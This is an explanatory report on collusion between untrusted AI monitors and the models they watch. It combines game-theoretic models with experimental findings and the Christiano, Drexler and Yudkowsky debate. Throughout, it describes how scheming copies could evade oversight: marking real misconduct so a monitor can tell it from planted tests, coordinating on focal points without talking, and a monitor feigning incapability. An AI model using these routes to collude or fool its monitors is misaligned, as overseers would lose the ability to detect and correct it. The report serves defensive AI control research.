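# Collusion between untrusted AI monitors and the models they watch: the game theory and the evidence

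## What an untrusted monitor is and what counts as collusion

An untrusted monitor is an AI model that checks the work of another AI model even though its developers cannot rule out that it would help the other one misbehave. In the simplest version, a company runs two instances, or copies, of the same language model, possibly with different prompts. One copy, called the policy, does a job such as writing software. The other, called the monitor, reads the policy's actions and reports any that look suspicious.

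A model that secretly works against its developers does so both as the monitor and as the model being watched, so the monitor may let through what it is meant to catch. Researchers analyzed this danger using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and argued that copies of the same model would collude. They made this argument well before they had models capable enough to test.

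### Why use a monitor nobody trusts

People cannot read everything that AI agents produce. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026), a study of coding agents working alone, notes that human review does not scale. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the economic reason, which is that models are cheaper, faster and more plentiful than human annotators. Developers therefore use models to check other models, and have to pick which model does the checking.

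That choice depends on whether a model might be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate with developers. A trusted model is one that its developers are confident is not scheming, usually because it is too weak to do so successfully. An untrusted model is capable enough that they cannot rule scheming out. Both labels describe the developers' confidence rather than the model's actual behavior, so an untrusted model may be entirely honest, and a trusted one may often be wrong.

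The drawback of a trusted monitor is that it is weak, and weaker models tend to be worse reviewers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested models that looked for errors in other models' output. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of real errors a reviewer finds with the share of its complaints that are right. The strongest reviewers scored about 32%. Lightweight ones scored between 24% and 27%, no better than the 27% of a model reviewing its own work. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) paired Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was the weaker programmer on the study's problems. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, the review repaired 3 failures and broke 13 solutions that had worked. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it repaired 26 failures and broke 5 working solutions. The gap in ability between a new model and one weak enough to trust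 is probably larger than the gap between those two.

Using the new model as its own monitor is appealing because it is the only reviewer certain to be as capable as the policy. But a developer who doubts that the model would work honestly without supervision has the same doubt about whether it would supervise honestly.

A developer can check a monitor with planted tests, which are fake cases of misconduct shown to the monitor to see whether it reports them. A capable, honest monitor will report most of them. A scheming monitor will too if it can tell them apart from real misconduct, but it won't report the real cases.

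### Two small games

Game theorists describe situations like this by listing the players, their options and their payoffs, which are numbers that measure how much each player values each outcome. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

Suppose two copies of a model review each other's code, and each has secretly added a flaw that serves its own goals. Each can report the other or keep quiet, and the developer rewards reports. Each cell below lists copy A's payoff, then copy B's.

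| | B keeps quiet | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps quiet** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A reports** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. Reporting is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is that both report and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual silence. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only the order of the payoffs matters, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) set out in their general version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They also apply the game to oversight, where agents that are each tempted to report face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and what game theorists call "cooperation" is what an overseer calls collusion. The developer therefore wants both agents to report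 and get 1 each.

The other game has no temptation in it. Two drivers meet on a road without markings, and each must choose a side.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, meaning that it has several equilibria and players gain by making matching choices. Both drivers choosing left is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing right. In a third, each driver tosses a coin, and each gets only half a point on average. Neither driver wants to cheat, but they can still fail to match because neither knows which side the other will take. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, describes a small experiment in which one copy of GPT-3.5 was trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and another on Indian rules, which send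 cars to the opposite side. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training.

What a policy and its monitor want determines which of the two games they are playing. If each copy cares about its own reward, a bonus for reporting creates the dilemma. If both care about the same outcome in the world, the bonus may not matter to the monitor, which leaves a coordination problem. The monitor still has to distinguish its partner's real misconduct, which it wants to let through, from planted tests, which it needs to report, so the two must settle on the same distinguishing mark. *Multi-Agent Risks* points out that two people rarely share exactly the same objectives, whereas developers can easily give two AI systems an identical goal. Copies of one model are an obvious candidate for sharing a goal in this way.

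### What counts as collusion

Definitions of collusion differ, which matters when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches. According to *Multi-Agent Risks*, collusion ordinarily means secretive cooperation between parties at somebody else's expense, but the survey uses the term for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems, including systems whose goals already agree. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sorts collusion by channel. In explicit collusion, agents discuss their strategy openly. In tacit collusion, they converge by watching one another's actions. In steganographic collusion, they hide signals in word choice or in the size and timing of a bid.

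*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion more narrowly. Agents collude only if they communicate and then take harmful actions. Ideally, the definition would also require that removing the communication would have stopped those actions. Testing this means rerunning events without the messages, so in practice the paper requires only communication followed by harm. It counts agents acting together without communicating as coordination rather than collusion.

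That line is hard to apply to a policy and its monitor. Rose and colleagues count watching another agent's past actions as communication, and the monitor does watch the policy, but the policy may never see anything from the monitor. In that case, two copies that reach the same plan because they reason alike would fall outside the definition, even though the monitor would still raise no alarm. Duclaux and colleagues instead define collusion by its result, as agents coordinating on an outcome that serves their own preferences and runs contrary to the purpose of the oversight. That definition is more useful here because it leaves open how the copies coordinate. The counterfactual test that Rose and colleagues propose can still provide evidence, because if cutting a channel ends the misconduct, the misconduct depended on something passing through that channel.

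### One bad code change, four explanations

Suppose a policy maintains billing software. It submits a change that makes the invoice page load faster but also removes the check that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, so any customer can now read any other customer's invoices. The monitor reads the change and approves it.

This may be collusion, meaning that the policy removed the check on purpose and the monitor saw the hole but approved it because the hole serves a goal they share. The approval alone is weak evidence of this, though. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, built simulated review boards of AI agents that vote on flawed code changes, some with secret colluders and some without. Honest boards sometimes approved the flawed change too. A detector that used only approval votes caught 15% of the collusion when limited to at most one false alarm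 per hundred honest boards. An instruction to collude doesn't amount to collusion either. In a parallel experiment with committees, they gave agents a collusive instruction and told them that the decision was theirs. By a broad count, 1,802 agents joined in and 560 refused.

Plain inability is the dullest explanation and often the likeliest. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review finished code without knowing who wrote it, half of it correct and half wrong. The models gave the right verdict 53% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. Seven of the ten accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. Cuadron and Gupta call those seven "lenient", but they mean a low bar for everyone's code. Set that against the billing example. A colluding monitor passes the bad change every time, and an incapable one passes it at least 77% of the time, so a single approval raises the odds of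 collusion over inability by a factor of 1.3 at most. (Their wrong implementations were ordinary bugs, and a missing access check might be easier to spot.)

Shared error is different from inability in that the monitor may be a good reviewer in general. The policy dropped the check because it believed, wrongly, that another part of the system performs it, and the monitor believes the same thing. Gorbett and colleagues give the arithmetic for two models judging the same false claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which the models wrongly accept such claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

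p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.5% of the claims. This overlap can't exceed 5%, the error rate of the better model. At that limit, the other model repeats every mistake the better one makes, so the second opinion is worthless. At a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of pairs of models, the formula gives an overlap of about 2.1%, four times the figure for independent errors. The overlap between copies of the same model should be closer to the limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between models that share a developer or base architecture, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more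 capable. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a code writer and a code reviewer from the same model family as two samples from the same source.

Agreement between the two models cannot expose an error like this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that adding judges that share the error does not help either without some outside reference. Gorbett and colleagues found a check that catches some shared errors. They present a claim and its opposite separately to both models, and if both models accept both claims, each must be wrong about one of them. In their worked example, two models share 10 errors in 100 such pairs, and the check exposes 6. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the check cannot distinguish from correct answers.

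The remaining case is leniency, in which a monitor judges some actions too favourably without any plan to do so. Such a monitor would have flagged the missing check in a stranger's code. To detect leniency, an experimenter has to keep the action the same and change only how it is presented. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) did this by showing code reviewers identical code under different job titles. Earlier field data from Google had shown that senior engineers met much less pushback than junior ones, but could not show whether their code was better or their reviewers were kinder. The experiment suggested, as a rough estimate, that bias accounts for a third of the gap. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to AI monitors. A model rates an action either in a fresh conversation or as something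 it has apparently just done itself, and it is often more lenient in the second case. The paper distinguishes this bias from collusion by scheming monitors, which would stay silent only after inferring that a copy's action was real and not part of an evaluation.

Together, these designs suggest four tests a developer could run on the billing monitor. The table shows the verdict each explanation predicts. These predictions are idealised, because a real monitor's verdicts can vary when the same test is repeated.

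| What the monitor sees | Collusion | Leniency | Shared error | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same flaw in a stranger's code | reports | reports | passes | passes |
| An equally subtle flaw of a kind the policy does not make | reports | reports | reports | passes |
| The policy's own change, moved to a fresh conversation | passes | reports | passes | passes |
| The policy's own change, when the monitor takes it for a planted test | reports | passes | passes | passes |

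No two columns match, so in principle the four explanations can be told apart. In practice, collusion is the hardest to identify. The bottom row requires the developer to know what the monitor takes for a test, which a scheming monitor would hide. A colluding monitor could also feign incapability by deliberately passing flawed work that isn't its copy's, though its developers might then replace it. And the row for a fresh conversation assumes that the monitor still recognises its copy's work when the context changes.

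The early theory of untrusted monitors dealt almost entirely with collusion. It made specific assumptions about what copies of a model would want, what they could signal, and how they would reason about each other. Which of those assumptions did later experiments confirm, refine, or contradict? And did the remedies now available to developers come from the theory or the experiments?

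## The argument made before there were experiments

AI control researchers look for ways to get useful work out of models that may be scheming. In 2023 and 2024, they treated collusion as the main weakness of untrusted monitoring, and they reasoned about remedies before measuring the problem. Khullar and colleagues trace the hypothesis to those years, but a handful of writers had been arguing since at least 2015 about whether AI systems meant to check one another would conspire instead.

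### Five premises

In full, the threat depends on five claims:

1. The monitor gains by staying silent about its copy's misconduct.
2. The monitor can tell real misconduct from a planted test.
3. The policy and the monitor can agree on a plan without talking.
4. Copies choose alike, so each can predict the other's decision from its own.
5. No one breaks ranks. If several monitors see the misconduct, all of them let it through.

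A developer who makes one of these claims false weakens the threat, though some of the claims can substitute for others. Copies that reliably make the same choices may be able to collude without agreeing on anything, and a monitor that doesn't share the policy's goal might still stay silent in return for a share of what the policy gains.

Game theorists already had a concept, imperfect recall, for describing whether a model can recognise a test. A player has imperfect recall if it can forget something it once knew. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to a game in which an evaluator tests a possibly misaligned AI before deciding whether to deploy it. An AI that can't distinguish the test from deployment is in the same position as a deployed AI that has forgotten taking the test. In the paper's example payoffs, the AI gets 1 if it takes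 its preferred action in deployment and 0 if the evaluator never deploys it.

Suppose the evaluator deploys only an AI that behaves well in the test. An AI that recognises the test behaves well there, misbehaves afterwards and gets a payoff of 1. An AI that doesn't recognise it must follow the same rule both times. If it always misbehaves, it fails the test, and if it never does, it gains nothing, so its best option is to misbehave at random with some probability p. This earns it p(1 − p) on average, which is at most 1/4. If it has to pass nine tests in a row, its best average falls to about 0.04. A scheming model therefore gains a lot from being able to recognise tests. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that the usual practice of testing AI agents in simulated environments depends on the assumption that the agents can't recognise the tests.

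A monitor may be better placed than the AI in that game, because the policy can help it by marking the real misconduct.

### Report or stay silent

A small game, devised for this report with invented payoffs, shows how the value of silence and the ability to spot tests interact. A scheming monitor reads a suspicious action, which is either real misconduct or a test planted by the developer, and decides whether to report it. Reporting has payoff r in both cases. Silence has payoff v if the misconduct is real, because the misconduct serves the monitor's goal. If the action is a test, silence has payoff −c, because the developer catches the monitor and retrains or replaces it. The monitor assigns probability q to the action being a test.

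On average, silence is worth (1 − q)v − qc, so the monitor prefers it when

(1 − q)v − qc > r, which is the same as q < (v − r) / (v + c).

With v = 10, c = 10 and r = 1, the monitor stays silent if q is below 0.45. If the developer raises r, the reward for reporting, to 5, the monitor stays silent only if q is below 0.25.

If the monitor can't tell tests from real misconduct at all, q is the share of suspicious actions that are tests. If the policy misbehaves once in 10,000 actions, the developer can raise q to 0.5, which is above both thresholds, by planting only one test per 10,000 actions.

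A distinguishing mark changes this. Suppose the developer plants ten tests for every real piece of misconduct, which would put q at 0.91 for a monitor with nothing else to go on. Now let every real case carry some mark that only a fraction f of the tests happen to carry. The monitor reports everything without the mark. When it sees the mark, the probability that it is looking at a test is

q = 10f / (10f + 1).

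If 5% of the tests carry the mark, q is 0.33, and the monitor stays silent when the reward for reporting is 1 but not when it is 5. If only 1% carry it, q is 0.09, and the monitor stays silent in both cases, even though tests outnumber real misconduct ten to one. The developer's protection therefore depends less on the number of tests than on how closely they resemble what the policy would really do. It also depends on whether the copies can settle on the same mark in advance, perhaps by both picking an option that stands out (a "focal point" in game theory).

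### Two ways for the pair to settle

The policy's choice of whether to misbehave also affects q. If it never misbehaves, every suspicious action is a planted test and q is 1.

Suppose the policy gains 10 from misconduct if the monitor stays silent, loses 10 if the monitor reports it, and gets 0 for behaving well. As before, v = 10, c = 10 and r = 1. Suppose also that when the policy misbehaves, a tenth of the suspicious actions are tests. Silence is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the monitor. Each cell lists the policy's payoff, then the monitor's average payoff per suspicious action.

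| | Monitor stays silent | Monitor reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy misbehaves** | 10, 8 | −10, 1 |
| **Policy behaves** | 0, −10 | 0, 1 |

This game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the policy misbehaves and the monitor stays silent. In the other, the policy behaves and the monitor reports everything suspicious, all of which the developer planted. Neither copy can move the pair from the second equilibrium to the first alone, because a policy that misbehaves in front of a reporting monitor loses 10, and a monitor that stays silent beside a well-behaved policy misses only tests. The pair therefore faces a coordination problem, like the two drivers on the unmarked road, except that the first equilibrium is better for both copies.

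The second equilibrium would look excellent from the outside. The developer would see a well-behaved policy and a diligent monitor, both of them scheming.

The policy takes the larger risk because it has to act first. With these payoffs, it should misbehave only if it assigns more than a 50% probability to the monitor staying silent. If the penalty for getting caught were 90 instead of 10, that probability would have to exceed 90%. Copies that choose alike have an advantage because the policy could use its own inclinations to predict the monitor's.

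The developer can remove the collusive equilibrium by making r larger than v. Reporting is then better for the monitor even when it is certain that the misconduct is real, so the policy can no longer rely on the monitor's silence. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proves a similar theorem for groups of embodied agents, in which a large enough "honesty deposit" makes reporting more rewarding than colluding. But a developer doesn't know v. If a monitor valued its copy's success at 1,000, with c at 10 and r at 1, it would stay silent until about 99% of suspicious actions were tests. Paying for reports, one of the countermeasures that came out of this theory, therefore raises the question of what a developer could credibly offer such a model.

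### The cookie thieves

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave an early worked example in his 2015 essay *On heterogeneous objectives*. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, who had claimed that anyone who can't achieve a goal safely with one AI shouldn't expect to do it safely with two or more.

In the example, two agents each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1 point. If the other agent interferes, it gains 1 and the thief loses 2. When both steal, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 1 if neither interferes and −1 if both do. If only one interferes, it gets 2 and the other gets −2. Interfering is better whatever the other agent does, so one would expect neither to risk stealing.

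Christiano calls this reasoning extremely brittle and shows how the agents can get around it. If they can make binding promises, each promises to interfere only if the other does, and both steal every day. If the designer rules out promises, repeated interaction can sustain the same collusion. If one betrayal ends the arrangement for good, an agent that interferes gets 2 today and nothing afterwards, while an agent that does not interfere gets 1 every day. Not interfering is at least as good for any agent that values tomorrow's payoff at half of today's or more.

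The designer could let the agents meet only once, but Christiano lists ways they might still coordinate. They might read each other's reasoning, talk, or communicate through whatever they can observe of each other. If they can do none of these, they may still coordinate because each knows how the other thinks. Even without that knowledge, one might be able to simulate the other. Christiano acknowledges that there may be more ways.

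A developer who uses a copy of a model to monitor it can close several of these routes by keeping the copies from talking and wiping their memory between tasks. But separating them doesn't close the route that copies are best placed to take, which is knowing how the other one thinks.

Christiano was nonetheless not convinced that collusion was a decisive problem. His reason was based on how developers train models. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts a model a little after each example so that it would have scored better on that example. For convex problems, in which small improvements never lead to a dead end, mathematicians can prove that the model's total loss over training is no greater than that of any fixed alternative facing the same examples, apart from a gap that grows more slowly than the number of examples. If the gap equaled the square root of that number,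 it would average 0.001 per example after a million examples.

In the cookie example, this means that training does not reward a model for letting a theft pass. The model does worse that day than an alternative that stops the theft, and because the comparison holds the other agent's behavior fixed, the model gets no credit for any goodwill it earns. This kind of training pushes each agent to interfere, even if both would be better off if neither did.

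*On heterogeneous objectives* also identifies the gap in this defence. Training a real neural network is not a convex problem, and the easiest way for training to solve many tasks might be to produce a sophisticated agent that has its own goals and makes decisions in a way that permits collusion. In 2015 Christiano saw little reason to think this plausible. But an untrusted monitor is by definition a model that might be such an agent. The guarantee describes the process that produced the monitor, and does not cover what the monitor will do if that process gave it a goal of its own. Christiano meant the defence for systems trained on immediate tasks, and he agreed that anyone who combines several goal-directed agents with conflicting long-term objectives should expect a compromise between those objectives.

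The essay's most lasting contribution to the dispute was its complaint that the case for inevitable collusion relied on many assumptions that no one had written down for others to assess.

### Drexler's case for large and varied groups

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, took up that complaint and went further, arguing that designers can readily avoid collusion even among superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. The report considers question-answering systems that might give deceptive answers to pursue goals their developers never intended. A familiar objection held that such systems could not usefully check each other because they would cooperate against their overseers. Drexler replied that successful collusion becomes less likely when there are more systems and when they differ more in capabilities, knowledge and roles.

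The report lists five conditions that help collusion and five that hinder it. The table below compares them with the simplest case of untrusted monitoring.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion | A policy with one copy as its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Two actors |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One report is enough to expose it |
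| Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | The same history, perhaps the same goal |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions that are mostly hidden | The monitor sees the policy's actions; repetition depends on the design |
| Common knowledge of the situation | Important facts that the actors don't all know | Shared knowledge from training, though the developer can keep the tests secret |

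When the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, collusion is easier because there are few actors and they are alike. The one clear advantage of this setup is that collusion fails if the monitor reports it, but that helps only if the monitor is willing to report it.

Drexler argued that the conditions that hinder collusion require little extra work because good engineering favors them anyway. A designer who wants good answers will have several different systems propose them and several others look for faults, and any one of these critics could disrupt a deception. Systems that start afresh on each problem have no history with one another. The designer can also usually limit each system to the information its task requires.

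In a footnote, Drexler considers the worst case, in which every superintelligent system infers that others like it exist and concludes that it should join them. He replies that systems that clever would also infer that different systems exist, including judges and competitors with opposed roles, and would see that deception is risky or infeasible. This is a good answer if the roles are really opposed. If the judges and competitors merely have different instructions and would all prefer the deception to succeed, clever systems would infer that too.

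A later experiment tested both numbers and variety, although in a market with no monitor. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for competing sellers and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level. Collusion weakened with four or five sellers, but it was stronger with three than with two. When the models pursued long-run profit, prices rose by 22% with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five.

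Some differences between the sellers also reduced the price increase. When one seller was a language model and the other a simpler program that learned to set prices by trial and error, the increase fell to between 2% and 8%. It fell to 10% when the two language models had different planning horizons, and to 7% when one had less market data than the other. A difference in size hardly mattered. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and one with 14 billion raised prices by 21%, with the larger leading and the smaller following. That is discouraging for a developer who hopes to prevent collusion by using a smaller relative of the policy as its monitor. However, collusion on prices is easier to sustain than collusion to hide misconduct, because a cartel can survive some undercutting, whereas one credible report can expose a policy.

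### Yudkowsky's case that capable systems would cooperate

Yudkowsky made the opposing argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In a world with humanity and 20 superintelligences that have different goals, Yudkowsky wrote, the natural equilibrium is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". Yudkowsky argued that people can't take part because, unlike the superintelligences, they can't reason reliably about the code of such systems.

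The next case on the list is close to untrusted monitoring. A developer asks one AI to design nanotechnology and another to check the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The checker seems to have no motive for silence, so v in the reporting game is zero. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer, v rises to the value of half a universe, which no reward for reporting can match.

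Yudkowsky adds a version that needs no unusual decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence in its plans, and this superintelligence will divide the universe between the designer and the checker. The checker can read the code and see that the offer is genuine, but the humans can't.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's argument, describes the ideal form of such a deal. The systems read each other's code, negotiate how much control each will have, and adopt a single shared goal that reflects the bargain. Because they would then want the same thing, their earlier rivalry would no longer help an overseer.

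Yudkowsky's argument requires that both parties be able to verify the deal, which he says excludes human-level intelligences. Copies of present-day models might still collude without a deal. The staple and paperclip systems have to negotiate because they have different goals, but two copies with the same hidden goal only have to solve the coordination problem.

*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* defends Yudkowsky's conclusion in plainer terms. It argues that there are fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly, so systems become more alike as they improve and can predict one another better. It compares them to two criminals whom the police question separately. If the two know each other well enough, each can guess which alibi the other will give, and their stories match without any planning. They know a third criminal, who represents humanity, less well. His story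 doesn't match theirs, and the mismatch exposes him even though the other two bear him no ill will.

The essay claims more broadly that powerful parties tend to exploit weaker ones, even when the powerful parties hate each other, because they can talk to each other faster. It imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other but meets each of them only now and then, while the powers negotiate with each other constantly. Before either power has decided whether to accept the tribe's offer, its rival has heard of the offer and made that power a better one.

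The evidence that systems are growing more alike is suggestive at best. One of the studies of shared error found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, but this doesn't show that they would make the same strategic choice. The argument about speed fits untrusted monitoring poorly, because a developer can let a monitor read the policy's actions without giving it a way to reply, which prevents the two from negotiating. They could then collude only by working out separately what to do, with the help of any message the policy hides in its work.

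### Objections on each side

Christiano replied to Yudkowsky the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, with two objections. The first is that reading code will not matter for early cooperation between AI systems, because these systems are likely to be messy and will have to study each other as people do, by watching behavior. This is a strong objection to the verified bargain between the staple and paperclip AIs. It is weaker against cooperation between copies, because a model may have some idea of what a copy of itself would do without reading its code.

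The other objection is that overseers don't have to rely on AI systems' inclinations. They can use training to select for systems that compete well, for example by searching until they find one that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. On this view, Yudkowsky's position requires both that AI systems are inclined to cooperate with each other and that selection on results people can verify fails to produce working checks. Evidence that they are inclined to cooperate doesn't establish that such selection fails.

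This helps less if the monitor recognises the cases used for selection. Training can reward a monitor only for catching misconduct that the developer already knows about, so these cases are effectively planted tests. A scheming monitor that recognised them would report every one and get the highest score in training. In the same essay, Christiano agrees that capable systems with a wide range of motives would perform well in training because doing so preserves their influence, but he argues that researchers can study such deception before it is too late.

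Drexler restated the argument later in 2022, adding restricted communication to the conditions that hinder collusion. The new version also clarified that the argument answers people who say all arrangements of AI systems would collude, by claiming that some arrangements resist collusion. An example of an arrangement that would fail does not refute this claim. The claim also does not defend every arrangement, and a policy monitored only by a single copy of itself meets few of Drexler's conditions.

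Yudkowsky's side could answer that people will choose the wrong conditions. If 20 systems are much cleverer than their designer and would all do better by cooperating, the designer should expect them to find an unforeseen way to do it. This is a reasonable worry about superintelligence, but it is hard to test because it applies to any design. The details of the design should matter more for models nearer to human ability.

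The two positions are also partly compatible. One intermediate view accepts Drexler's case for large groups of AIs carefully made different from one another, but sides with Yudkowsky on an unrestricted contest between two players, where it expects the chance of collusion to approach certainty as the players become superintelligent. Two players need only one agreement, and neither has to worry about a third exposing them. The simplest form of untrusted monitoring also has two players, the monitor and the model it watches.

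### Twenty monitors

Much of the disagreement is about whether monitors decide independently. Suppose that 20 monitors read the same piece of misconduct and each stays silent with probability 0.9. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 stay silent is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so monitors that would each catch the misconduct only 10% of the time would together catch it about 88% of the time. If their decisions are perfectly correlated, all 20 stay silent with probability 0.9, and 20 monitors are no better than one.

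In between, a simple model is that the monitors all act on one shared decision with probability ρ and decide independently otherwise, which makes ρ the correlation between any two of them. The chance that all 20 stay silent is then

0.9ρ + 0.12(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.25, the chance is 0.32. That correlation is about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between different models' answers to questions, so it is only a stand-in here. Raising the number of monitors from 20 to 100 lowers the chance to 0.225, and adding more barely lowers it further, because a quarter of the time the group is in effect a single monitor. Large numbers protect the developer only to the extent that the monitors differ, so Drexler's conditions about numbers and variety both have to hold.

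The number of monitors also changes each monitor's best choice. In the reporting game, silence about real misconduct had a payoff of 10. With 20 monitors, a silent monitor gets that payoff only if the other 19 also stay silent. If each does so independently with probability 0.9, the chance that all 19 stay silent is about 0.135, so the expected payoff from silence about real misconduct is only 1.35. With c = 10 and r = 1, silence is now the better choice only if q is below about 0.03, compared with 0.45 for a single monitor. A few planted tests would be enough to make the monitor report. Each monitor that starts reporting also lowers the expected payoff from silence for the rest, so the conspiracy could collapse quickly.

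Perfectly correlated copies don't have this problem. If one monitor stays silent, the other 19 do too, and when each monitor's decision accounts for this, the threshold returns to 0.45.

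## How agents can agree without talking

If a scheming policy marked its real misconduct with a signal absent from planted tests, a scheming monitor would know when to stay silent. But the two copies can't discuss which signal to use, so each has to guess what the other will choose. People can often coordinate without communicating, and Schelling (1980) explained how in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a book on bargaining first published in 1960.

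### Puzzles without a right answer

Schelling, an economist, describes a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no agreed meeting place. The wife will go wherever she expects her husband to go, so he has to guess what she expects, not where she would like to wait. They need a place so obvious that each is sure the other finds it obvious too. Such a place is called a focal point, or Schelling point.

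Schelling tried similar puzzles on an informal sample of about 40 people, who had to give matching answers to win.

| Puzzle | Answers |
|---|---|
| Choose heads or tails | 36 chose heads, 6 chose tails |
| Circle 7, 100, 13, 26, 99 or 555 | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 ticked the upper left corner |
| Choose a time to meet in New York | Nearly everyone chose noon |
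| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | 36 of 41 divided it equally |

Standard equilibrium theory predicts none of this. In the grid puzzle, it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to tick the upper left corner, but the same is true of every other square, and all 16 equilibria have the same payoffs. The theory can't single out the corner because its description of a game includes the payoffs but not what the options look like or are called. Two players who chose at random would match one time in 16, whereas two people drawn at random from Schelling's sample would both have ticked the corner about a third of the time.

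Focal points are usually both prominent and unique. In one of Schelling's experiments, people chose a meeting place on a map that showed one house and many crossroads. The 11 who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one. Prominence also depends on who the players are. Anyone lost on a round plain might head for the middle, but on an irregular plain only mathematicians would expect to meet at the center of gravity. Copies of a model have the same knowledge, so they could use a focal point that hardly anyone else would think of.

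### Why some options stand out

Economists have proposed two main explanations of how people find focal points. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a player at the lowest level follows gut preference and chooses whatever comes to mind first. A player one level up guesses that choice and makes the same one, the next level responds to that player, and so on. In the theory of team reasoning, a player instead asks which rule would work best if both players followed it, and follows that rule.

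Cognitive hierarchy theory and team reasoning can lead to different answers. Suppose the options are Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Florida probably comes to mind first, so cognitive hierarchy theory favors it. A team reasoner might choose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, because the rule "choose the odd one out" picks out a single option. People in Nottingham who tried to match each other on this question mostly chose Florida. But when Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) tested the theories against each other in *Explaining Focal Points*, one experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, so people may well use both.

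Under cognitive hierarchy theory, two copies of a model could make the same choice just because the same options come to mind first. Team reasoning would require more, because each copy would have to think of itself and the other as a team.

### When the players want different things

Players often prefer different matches. Schelling had people choose heads or tails. If both players chose heads, A got $3 and B got $2, and if both chose tails, the prizes were reversed. Still, 16 of 22 As and 15 of 22 Bs chose heads, so a random pair would have matched 58% of the time. If everyone had chosen the side that offered them $3, nobody would have won anything. Schelling concluded that the disadvantaged player often gives in because the other player expects it.

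But Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, later found that salient labels help players coordinate much less when payoffs are even slightly unequal. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) give the figures in a review, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*. Players chose between options called X and Y. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, which gives a random pair a 64% chance of matching. When one player got ten cents more for matching on X and the other got ten cents more for matching on Y, the chance fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. It was still below 50% when the gap was $1 or $5.

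In another experiment in the review, two players separately claimed discs on a board and earned nothing if they both claimed the same disc. When two discs had equal value, placing one near each player raised average earnings from 47% to 84% of the money available. When one disc was worth 6 and the other 5, the same cue raised earnings from 49% to 65%. When one was worth 10 and the other 1, the cue made almost no difference.

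When unequal payoffs make agreement less common, most of the drop comes from conflict over which match to choose, rather than from a dislike of unequal outcomes. Isoni and colleagues tested this with a game in which the same player got the larger share whichever way the pair matched, so the two had no reason to prefer different matches. Pairs agreed more often in this game than in games where the players preferred different matches, even when the shares were 17 and 4.

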